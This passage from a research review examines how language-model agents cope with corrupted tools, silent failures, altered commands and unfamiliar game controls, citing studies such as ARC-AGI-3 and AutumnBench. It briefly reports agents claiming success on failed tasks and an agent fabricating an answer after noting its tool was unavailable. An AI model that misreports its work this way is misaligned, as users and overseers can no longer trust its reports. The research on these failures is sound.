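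Agents use tools to find out what they don't know, so these rates alone don't show that the models relied too much on their tools. The researchers also looked only at questions that a model could answer correctly without a tool. On those, wrong results replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time in search, 26.8% in summaries and 33.5% in calculations. A model counted as knowing an answer if it was right in at least two of three attempts, so it may have been only moderately sure of some answers, like the agent that was 80% sure. That uncertainty is a weaker reason to switch answers when the fact never changes. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after seeing the corrupted results.

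The models repeated the value in the search results 12.6% of the time even when it was plainly the wrong kind of answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

For calculations, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool, so the source of the number may not explain the whole difference. There was no such gap for search answers and summaries.

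### Do the extra calls count as tests?

Models often made more calls when a tool's results were corrupted than when they were correct. The increase was clearest with the code executor, where nearly every model made more calls. But the extra calls weren't necessarily tests, because an agent might also repeat a calculation hoping for a more usable result.

Even a deliberate test call may not reveal the fault. The researchers inserted the same wrong answer into every set of search results for a question, so a second search would seem to confirm the first. Searching for a fact the agent already knew wouldn't expose the fault either, because only the answer to the original question was wrong.

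The code executor was much easier to test, because it multiplied every number it printed by some factor. If the factor was 1.5, it would return 6 for 2 + 2. As long as the factor stayed the same, the agent could divide later results by 1.5 and keep using the tool.

This difference may explain how well instructions to check results worked. The researchers told six models either to verify conflicting results with more tool calls or to compare them with what the models already knew. The table shows the percentage of wrong results that the models adopted.

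| Tool | No advice | Told to verify | Told to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4 | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| Helper agent | 39.0 | 35.2 | 29.3 |
| Code executor | 40.2 | 30.4 | 31.2 |

The instruction to verify helped most with the code executor, where another call could expose the fault. The instruction to compare worked better for search and summaries, but it also made models doubt correct results. It lowered their accuracy with an uncorrupted search tool from 94.2% to 90.9%, while the instruction to verify did not change it.

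Many agents had already noticed a conflict without being told to look for one, but didn't act on it. When two Qwen models gave a wrong calculation as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across search and calculation, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong result.

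### Impossible values and empty results

An error can spread much further when an agent uses one tool's output as another tool's input. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 327 shopping-related tasks and a library of 1,665 tools that the agents had to search by description. On some runs, the benchmark replaced tools the agent needed but always left at least one other way to finish the task.

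Suppose an agent needs a tool that looks up a refund's status, but that tool has been replaced. The replacement might return an error message, be a similar tool that looks up an order's status, or look exactly like the right tool but return "tuna" as the refund status. The last kind, which fails silently, lowered accuracy the most in all four models that Liu and colleagues compared.

Agents rarely called tools with the wrong description, which made up at most 3% of the replacements they called. They also never used an error message as the input to a later call. But after a silent failure, they used the bad value in a later call 42.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 55.9% of the time. An agent can see that "tuna" isn't a refund status without running a test, so this too was a failure to use evidence it already had.

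Telling agents to explore more did little to help. Liu and colleagues did this up to five times per task, whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, and most models improved by less than five percentage points. In failed runs with replaced tools, 71.1% of unhelpful calls came after the agent had already found a useful tool, so its problem was often choosing among the tools it had found.

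The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 80.6% of its failures with replaced tools, even though it had been told that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without settling on an answer in 85.1% of its failures, while Llama 3.3 70B answered with a wrong value in 71.7%.

An agent's training may affect how it responds to a silent failure. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues described in the previous section, some tools returned an empty result with no warning. The agent trained by imitation and the one trained by reinforcement learning both lost accuracy, and both adapted less well the longer they had trained.

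Lv and colleagues also changed what familiar tools did and described the changes accurately, so the agents only had to read the descriptions. One tool had multiplied a value by 0.5 and now multiplied it by 0.1, but the imitation-trained agent tended to keep using the old factor. In another test, a tool kept its familiar name, but its new description told agents not to use it. This change lowered accuracy by 29.8 percentage points before any training and by 50.4 points after the longest imitation training. The drop was only 4.1 points when training included the altered demonstrations described earlier.

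When an essential tool failed and had no substitute, the agent trained by reinforcement learning often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues suggest it did this because its training rewarded correct answers and never rewarded declining to answer.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Even an explicit error message may not stop an agent from making the same call again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied this in six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models assigned an average probability of 6% to one of four possible calls. After they saw that call fail, the probability rose to 54%.

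To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. This separates two effects on the log-probability of writing the same call again:

total change = effect of the call being in the record + effect of the error message

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the log-probability of repeating the failed call rose by an average of 13.91 (natural log), with 11.67 due to the presence of the call and 2.24 due to the error message. The presence of the call typically made the model about 117,000 times more likely to write that exact text again, and the error message raised this by a further factor of nine. These factors are so large because any exact string of text is very unlikely without the earlier call. Across the six models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total change.

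Gumaan concludes that the models mainly copy text they have just seen. In a second experiment, on repairing programs, error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the copying effect was far stronger. The small reduction shows that the repetition wasn't simply a failure to process errors.

If copying is the cause, hiding the failed call from the model should help. Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of the error, which removed 76% of the effect. Another remedy left the record unchanged but blocked the model from writing a failed call again. Gumaan then had one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks under each of several conditions. The table shows the share of its failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure.

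| After a failed call | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Show the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Show a description instead of the call | 16% | 33% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Show the call but block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse because it put the model back where it was when it chose that call, and a model that always picks its most likely output will choose the same call again. Blocking repeats was the only change that clearly reduced them. The smaller reductions from the instruction and the description could be due to chance. But blocking didn't help the model solve more tasks, because it didn't give the model a better idea of what to try.

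These results suggest that a model may repeat a call without believing it will work, which makes repeated calls a less reliable measure of belief. However, copying may explain little of the stale calling in ScrambleToolBench. The effect was weaker in larger models within each family, and Gumaan tested no model close to the size of the ScrambleToolBench agents.

### Commands that change on the way

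A tool that works normally can also seem to have changed if the command it receives differs from the one the agent wrote. Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had issued on Windows during 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Each command passes through several layers of software before it runs, and any layer can alter it. The researchers replayed the commands without running them and compared what each layer received with what the agent had sent.

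12.0% of the commands with code, escape sequences or long text changed on their way through Claude Code's Bash tool. No others changed, so the rate across all 32,259 Bash commands was about 2.8%. Claude Code's commands arrived intact on Linux.

The software either merged pairs of backslashes into single ones or cut off very long commands. When it merged backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Cutting off a command did produce an error, but the message attributed it to the agent's text, which had been correct.

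Such messages can lead an agent to rewrite a command that was already correct. In one test, 13 models had to save a change to a program along with a note that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the software altered it, and the saved note was right in only one of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the task had failed.

Someone who reads only the agent's record can make the same mistake. Human reviewers with access to evidence outside the record agreed on the causes of 102 failures and attributed 56 of them to the software that delivered the command. A language-model judge that read the record attributed 97 to the agent's model. Experiments on changed tools therefore also need a check that commands arrive as written.

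An agent could test for merged backslashes by printing a quoted pair and counting how many come back. But knowing about the fault may not be enough to work around it. When Yang and colleagues showed two Qwen2.5 models each command both as sent and as received, the models didn't complete significantly more tasks.

Repairing the delivery of commands worked better. Yang and colleagues' program, INTACT, sends each command by a route where the faulty layer can't alter it, or blocks the command. It recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures in which a command had changed, and added about four milliseconds per rerouted command in Claude Code.

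### Building tests into the agent's work

Developers can also have a program test tools before an agent needs them. *ZhuLong* (2026) describes an agent that does this for chip-design software with incomplete documentation. It looks for gaps in the documentation, such as whether a function accepts negative numbers or an empty list, and forms a hypothesis about each. It then writes a minimal test case for each, uses the results to decide what to test next, and stops when it is confident enough. Because the testing happens in advance, a failed test doesn't disrupt a user's task.

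*SilentProbe* (2026) uses a similarly small test to find silent failures in live web services. The test makes three calls that differ in only one parameter and compares the responses. Suppose an agent searches a calendar with no category, with a valid category and with a nonsense one. If the nonsense category returns the same events as no category, the service is probably ignoring values it doesn't recognise. The test needs three calls per parameter and shows only how the service treats the values tried.

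In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a program contacts each service and records examples of its responses. The program is instructed to make a minimal, low-risk trial call when a tool's behaviour is unclear. An agent then attempts tasks with the tools, and a language model uses the successes and failures to write better descriptions. This work has to be repeated for every new tool, so Guo and colleagues trained another model to write such descriptions without calling the tool.

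With these descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of multi-step tasks, compared with 33.5% with the original ones. But rewriting the descriptions using only general writing guidelines raised the figure to 41.5%, so what the model learned from earlier calls may have added only about three points. On single-step tasks, the descriptions based on the guidelines alone did slightly better. A description also can't cover changes that happen after it is written.

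Another option is to tell the agent to experiment. In one prompt, Hallinan and colleagues tell an agent that is unsure what a tool does to make its best guess and try the tool with plausible inputs. In their more cautious chess prompt, they tell the agent never to choose a worse move for the sake of exploration. This avoids tests that could hurt its game, but an agent that wrongly thinks a chess program is weak may never find out otherwise. Neither prompt would help much if the agent is sure it knows what its tool does. Trial calls also need the precautions described earlier, such as working on a copy of the data.

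Checking an outcome before retrying is useful when the agent can't tell whether a call worked. Suppose a request to send a welcome message times out. The message may have gone out anyway, and a retry would then send it twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a program that first looks up whether the action took effect and retries only if it did not. Each retry carries a label that lets the service recognise a duplicate request. The lookup is a safe test because it doesn't change anything.

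They compared this program with an agent that retried at once. The test used a simulator with two office tasks and one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest rate of faults, checking first raised success at setting up a customer account from 64% to 100%. It also reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on that task and from 76% to 20% on a task about recording invoices. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The agent that retried at once was also told not to check and not to use duplicate-request labels, so the results don't show how often an agent would check without being told.

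In a separate run, Mansoor and colleagues tested a version that checked but never retried. It succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying at once. The difference between the two versions that checked may be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from the check. The main drawback is that a developer has to write a separate check for each task. Each check must also cover everything the action was meant to do, because an invoice record can exist but lack the amount.

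## Do language models discover the controls of games that come without instructions?

Learning controls for the first time differs from noticing that familiar ones have changed. Someone starting an unfamiliar game expects to experiment, but an agent whose controls change without notice may see no need to. Xu and colleagues' agents, for example, relied on outdated experience.

A model that can discover unknown controls could relearn its own after a change, but it might not notice that they had changed. Even a model that fails to work out a new game's controls might still recover from a change to familiar ones. A new game often hides its goal as well as its controls, whereas an agent recovering from a swap of two keys still knows its goal and has only a few mappings to consider.

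### What players see in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 puzzle games built to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and chooses one action. A game offers some or all of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The keys have uninformative names such as "ACTION3". Nothing moves while the player is thinking.

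The instructions for language models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest covers only how to reply. Nobody tells the model what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. As in the self-orienting games described earlier, it may also have to find out which figure it controls.

Trying each key once takes at most five presses, but there are 4,096 cells to click, so a player has to guess which ones are worth trying. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation set a limit of one success in 10,000 random attempts at a level, although some first levels are easier, such as that of the game ls20, which random play wins one time in 355.

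Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game the first time they see it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time:

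level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model that uses twice as many actions as the median person who completed the level scores 25%, and one that uses five times as many scores 4%. The run ends beyond that limit of five times. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Test actions count toward a model's total, but people also needed some. Later levels carry more weight, so tests in early levels lower the score less. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose people take 20 actions on every level. A model that uses 20 extra actions for tests in the first level, and then plays as efficiently as people, scores 95%. If it skips those tests and wastes 20 actions in the fifth level instead, it scores 75%.

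### What the early models got wrong

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on this test, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. A model could score 0.5% by completing only the first level of about four of the 55 games, at human speed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% of episodes in Toh and colleagues' experiment with reassigned tool names. Reassigned tools are probably easier to work out than a game's controls because each action reveals more. A tool's output usually shows what the tool does, but in a game the model sees only that some coloured cells have moved, and has to work out what the movement is for.

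ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models learned what a single action did but not how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero. In cn04, Opus 4.7 found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, but by step 60 it was pursuing a kind of progress that did not exist in the game.

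These failures are weak evidence about how agents handle changed controls. An agent whose keys have switched places already knows what its actions are for and mainly needs to work out which key does what, as Opus 4.7 did in cd82.

But Opus 4.7 also misread the effects of some individual actions. In ka59, it completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The same clicks won the level anyway, so winning did not test this belief. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 instead clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

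Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one explanation too early and act on it, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more explanations without committing to any. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

Both models also mistook new games for well-known ones. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 compared ls20 with Breakout, a game where the player hits bricks with a ball, and wrote that "the central object might be the ball". This is the problem described earlier, in which the set of hypotheses doesn't include the correct one.

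The analysis gives examples of these errors but does not report how often each occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from separate runs in which ARC Prize asked for fuller explanations, which may have affected how the model played.

### From under 1% to the human level

Later models scored much higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported another large gain in September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as of December, which the table shows as percentages.

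| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations.

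Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. This kind of harness doesn't contain the rules of the games, so the model still has to discover the controls. The harness does give the model a memory of its own reasoning. Without that memory, the model may have to repeat a test because it no longer has a record of what the first result meant. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark from general settings that every customer can use, and accepts the second kind.

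ARC Prize's other figures fit this explanation. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium up. More reasoning at each step may have partly made up for the lost reasoning. The maximum-effort run in the standard set-up also cost less than the medium one (about $26,000 compared with $48,000) because the model finished games in fewer actions.

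GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. An agent that pressed keys at random or tried every cell in turn could not have done this. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote the rules of a game as logical statements in its own shorthand, and used them to track the game and plan its moves.

### Discovery or recognition?

A model may need few actions because it chooses good tests or because it already has a good idea of the rules. The Decoder reports some evidence from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below the earlier Opus 4.8.

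Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable-class models by about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with Fable 5 on Witness. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Ning says the pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type. The Witness results can't establish what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on, and these results don't cover the stronger models that followed.

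Knowing what to expect also helps after a remapping, as it did for Attri's programs, but it carries the same risk when the real rule is of an unfamiliar kind.

Developers can also make a model check its ideas more systematically. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, compare the program's predictions with everything that had happened so far, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test.

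An agent can test a new rule against past outcomes without taking further actions. If the grid-world agent suspects a swap, it can first check whether a swap would explain every move since its controls stopped working as expected. It needs another key press only if more than one explanation remains.

Some of the improvement may have come from replaying low-scoring games with more reasoning and keeping the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and a harness that suits one game may not help with another. In the foundation's trials, a harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on a different game.

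### Finding a changed rule in AutumnBench

AutumnBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separates learning about a world from using what one has learned. It has 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in total. The player first explores a world without a goal and decides when to stop, then must fill in a hidden part of a recording, reach a target arrangement, or say when a rule changed. The researchers tested 517 people and five reasoning models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B.

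The change-detection task is the most similar to a remapping. One rule of the world changes partway through, and the player has to identify the first step at which they saw something that was impossible under the old rules. This definition matters because 17 of the benchmark's 43 worlds include random events. For example, if "left" had always moved the player right one time in 20, another move to the right would not count as a change.

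Naming the correct step, or the one just before it, scores 1. Naming any earlier step scores 0, and naming a later one loses credit gradually. If the change shows at step 20, for example, naming step 40 scores 0.71 and naming step 60 scores 0.44. The score for a later step never falls below about 0.2, so a player who noticed nothing and named a very late step would still get some credit. A low score therefore isn't evidence that a player detected the change.

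The human score was higher than all five models' scores in every world and on all three kinds of task. That score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each task, while each model had only one attempt. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, the human score counts as right if at least five of the 20 people were right. The comparison shows that people who are trying hard can do these tasks, but it overstates the average participant's lead over a model.

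Models also often failed to revise their beliefs. Some recognised that an observation contradicted a rule they had learned, but still used the old rule to make predictions. This happened most often when they had to fill in the hidden part of a recording.

### Resets as experimental controls

While exploring, the player can reset the world to its starting state or wait one step without acting. Both help the player work out which changes its actions cause, because in 25 of the 43 worlds things visibly change even if it does nothing. Suppose the player presses "up" on the third step and a lamp lights. The key may have lit it, or the lamp may light by itself then. If the player resets, repeats the first two steps and then waits instead of pressing "up", the lamp will light again only if it didn't need the key. The reset is important because it also restores anything hidden, such as a timer, so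 the two runs differ only in the key press.

People reset at least once in every world, and in 33 of the 43 worlds they reset more often than the models did on average. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 worlds, while o3 reset in all but three.

People were also more likely than the models to repeat their actions after a reset. The researchers measured this by finding the longest series of actions that appears in the same order before and after the reset. If a player chooses "left, left, up, click" before a reset and "left, left, down, click" after it, three of the four actions match, which gives a ratio of 0.75. The average ratio was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

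An experimenter would isolate a cause by repeating a sequence with one difference. But people may also have repeated actions out of habit, or because they had forgotten what happened the first time. The models had less need to repeat actions because they could see the full record of the session. The researchers suggest that people use resets to test hypotheses, and note that a further experiment would be needed to show whether this caused people's better results.

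Two of the study's other comparisons are less convincing. Resets and waits each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of every model's. However, the calculation, as described in the study, counts each distinct action once, so a model's share of resets would fall if it clicked on many different cells, no matter how often it reset. The worlds also kept moving for people, three to eight times per second, so any pause to think counted as a wait, while the models had unlimited time for each move.

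The researchers also found that people's choices became more predictable as they explored, which they interpreted as more purposeful behaviour. Their measure runs from 0, for an agent that nearly always does the same thing, to 1, for one that uses all its actions equally often. An agent that presses "left" 17 times out of 20 and each of the other three keys once scores 0.27 whether or not "left" works, so skilled play and persisting with a key that doesn't work can get the same score.

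A good way for an agent to check for changed controls would be to reset the world, repeat the key presses recorded in an earlier session and compare the results step by step. A short sequence can include every key, and if nothing in the world is random, the first mismatch shows that something has changed. All five models in this study predate the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so newer ones may make better use of resets.

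### Working out a hidden machine

Individual tests in a game are hard to judge when nobody knows the best way to explore it. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* describes a simpler problem for which efficient methods already exist. The agent has to work out a hidden automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each input. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a certain sequence of inputs (a membership query) or whether a proposed machine is correct (an equivalence query).

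Suppose the machine has a lamp and two keys. The lamp is on at the start, key A switches it on or off, and key B does nothing. "Accepts" means that the lamp is on at the end of a sequence. A classical algorithm called L-star, which dates from 1987, would ask about these sequences:

| Keys pressed from the start | Lamp |
|---|---|
| None | On |
| A | Off |
| B | On |
| A, A | On |
| A, B | Off |

The first two answers show that there are at least two states. The other three fit a machine with exactly two states, in which A moves between them and B changes nothing. The algorithm proposes this machine, and an equivalence query confirms it.

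If the lamp stayed off for good after three presses of A in a row, the same five answers would lead to the same proposal, but the proposal would be wrong. The reply to the equivalence query would then include a sequence for which the proposal gives the wrong result, such as four presses of A. Each counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a machine with n states takes at most n proposals. *L*LM* (2024) notes that the number of membership queries is polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than the number of possible sequences.

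Language-model agents sometimes work out small machines, but their success falls sharply as the number of states grows, and they remain far behind the classical algorithms. Reasoning models do clearly better than other models. The agents' errors include planning queries poorly, failing to combine the answers they already have, and constructing bad hypotheses. L-star, one of the classical algorithms, avoids such errors by keeping every answer in a table and choosing each membership query to fill a gap in it. A language-model agent that can write and run code could do the same, so some of the difference in performance may come from poor record-keeping.

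Both the agents and the algorithms can be told whether their model is complete, but an agent whose controls have changed usually can't. *L*LM* points out that equivalence queries are often unavailable in practice, and that programs replace them with random checks or with queries that distinguish the remaining candidates. Random checks can miss a rare rule. If a lamp lights only after one particular sequence of 20 presses on two keys, a random sequence of that length has about a one in a million chance of lighting it. Queries on which the candidates disagree have a high expected information gain, but they help only if the true machine is among the candidates.

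L-star also starts each membership query from the same initial state, so an agent using it on a real system needs a way to reset that system.

Knowing how a machine works makes it much easier to recover when its controls change. If an agent has learned the two-state lamp and someone may have swapped its keys, the agent can check by pressing B once from the start. The lamp stays on if the keys are normal and goes off if they are swapped. An agent that discarded its model and started again with L-star would need all five membership queries and another equivalence query.

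## What does testing, or its absence, show about model-based reasoning?

A well-chosen test action looks like evidence that an agent reasons with a world model, because the point of a test lies in outcomes the agent has not yet seen. The argument has four steps:

1. Pressing a key only to see what it does uses up a move and may put the agent at risk.
2. The press is worth making only if the agent treats several mappings as possible, predicts different outcomes under at least two of them, and will act differently depending on the outcome.
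3. An agent that presses the key for this reason must therefore represent several mappings and predict what would follow from each.
4. Choosing actions by such predictions is model-based reasoning.

The conditions for a worthwhile test follow from the value of information and are hard to dispute. The weaker claim is that an agent tests because it has judged that these conditions hold, since it can make useful tests without weighing them up. A programmer may have worked out that testing is worthwhile and written it into the policy, or training may have rewarded testing so often that it became a habit.

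### Testing from habit

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that tries out actions in games without instructions. It records every game state it has reached and the actions it has tried there. If the current state has untried actions of high enough priority, it picks one of them at random. Otherwise it heads for the nearest state with such actions. Someone who watched it try each key once could think it was experimenting, but it never predicts what an untried action will do.

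*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compares a similar explorer with and without a world model. The version with the model predicts the next picture for each untried action and uses these predictions to rank the actions by novelty. But until it has recorded five of its own prediction errors, it chooses at random, just like the version without a model, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their first few tests.

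A model can make later tests more efficient. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a program that directs its exploration towards errors in its world model. With 400 actions per game, it solved 13 of 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. It solved eight without directed exploration, and seven when occasional random exploration replaced it. How well an agent chooses its tests is therefore better evidence of reasoning than whether it tests.

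### Learning to experiment from examples

An agent can pick up the habit of testing just by imitation. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent only to imitate an expert's actions. Each episode had five variables with new causal links between them. The agent had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one named variable as large as possible.

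The expert set each variable once, starting with a random one and continuing in order. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such a fixed sequence is easy to learn. The agent could therefore reproduce the whole testing phase without representing any hypotheses.

The agent's use of its test results is better evidence of model-based reasoning than the testing itself, since a memorised routine can also collect results. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended most strongly on D, or on another variable that acted through D. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward when it had to maximise E. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. A memorised routine wouldn't cover a causal link that never appeared in training.

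This reply to the habit objection supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. The agent used its test results flexibly, but that doesn't show that it tested because it expected them to be useful. In the grid world, an agent might habitually press all four keys after any surprise, then use what it learns to plan a route. It would be using a model to plan but not to decide whether to test.

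A second experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to set each marked variable once and leave the others alone, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen. This is more flexible than repeating a fixed sequence, but an agent could do the same by following the rule "set each marked variable once", which requires no predictions.

Language models could learn such routines from the many experiments and debugging sessions described in their training text. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of finding which feature of some objects earned a reward. The answer in the examples was always one of two features, such as colour or shape. The model could then discover that a third feature, such as texture, earned the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.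 All of these worlds were small, and the causal networks had no feedback loops.

Toh and colleagues' agents may have relied on such a routine when they tried one tool name after another and rarely followed the chain in their own records.

### Knowing without testing

When tests offer little benefit, an agent may skip them even if it has a model, so their absence doesn't show that it lacks one. One of Attri's programs kept an exact belief over nine mappings and made no separate tests, yet it recovered almost as often as the programs that did.

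An agent may work out that it should explore and still not do so, even when a test would help. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested the language model Gemma2 27B on tasks where it had to find the most rewarding of several options. A standard method scores each option by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the agent has rarely tried it. The model's written calculations of these scores were correct 87% of the time, but even then it chose the highest-scoring option only 21% of the time. It chose the best option it had already tried 58% of the time.

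*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures this kind of failure in a nine-by-nine grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model gpt-oss-20b made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts. Each time, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate from the model's internal activity where it took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also used its choices to estimate how much it valued each state. The gap is then

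gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

where both values depend on the estimated belief. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a goal worth 1 is on its left, and otherwise expects it on the right. If it goes right, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Knowing for certain where the goal was would be worth a further 0.2. A test could recover the 0.2, but not the 0.6 that the agent loses by ignoring what it already believes.

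The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its actions closer to its beliefs. Those beliefs also became less definite, as the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Misreading the grid doesn't explain the gap, which was 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after it in the 2,465 decisions where the classifiers got everything right. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Its preferred action changed 682 times during the sampled reasoning, but the accuracy of its reports about the current situation changed in only 14 of those cases.

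These estimates are rough. In states not seen in training, the classifiers found the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of the model's choices, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore be measurement error. The controls also never changed, and the model had no record of its earlier moves, so it could not have learned anything from a test.

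*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) covers a situation closer to a remapping. The researchers tested 18 systems, nearly all of them fast models that pick an option without reasoning in writing. In customer-service cases, they edited one field of a record so that company policy required a different tool call. The systems almost always read the new value correctly but changed their call in only 22% to 72% of cases, depending on the system. An observer who saw only the unchanged calls would conclude that the systems had missed the edit.

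Part of the problem was combining facts. In another test, four facts and a short list of rules determined the right action. One fast model, JEV, was right every time when it received a plain list of the facts, but only 79.1% of the time when it had to find them in a record of events. JEV could find the facts, since ordinary code that applied the rules to its answers about each fact was right 99.6% of the time.

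GPT-6.1, the only reasoning model, had read every tested fact correctly in 85% of the cases where its action was marked wrong. Many of these actions were not real errors, since in three simulated environments between 34% and 96% of them were as good as the listed answer.

An agent that reasons in writing can notice a problem and still respond to it badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models run a simulated import business for 26 weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion. The models identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Two of the four still did worse overall than a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign, partly because their responses cost more than the losses they prevented.

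Asking an agent what it believes may not show whether it reasons from a model of its situation either. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), classifiers recovered more accurate information about an opponent from a language model's internal activity than the model gave when asked, although the difference was smaller in the most advanced models. Similarly, people can understand that a screen is mirrored while their automatic corrections keep going the wrong way.

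### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

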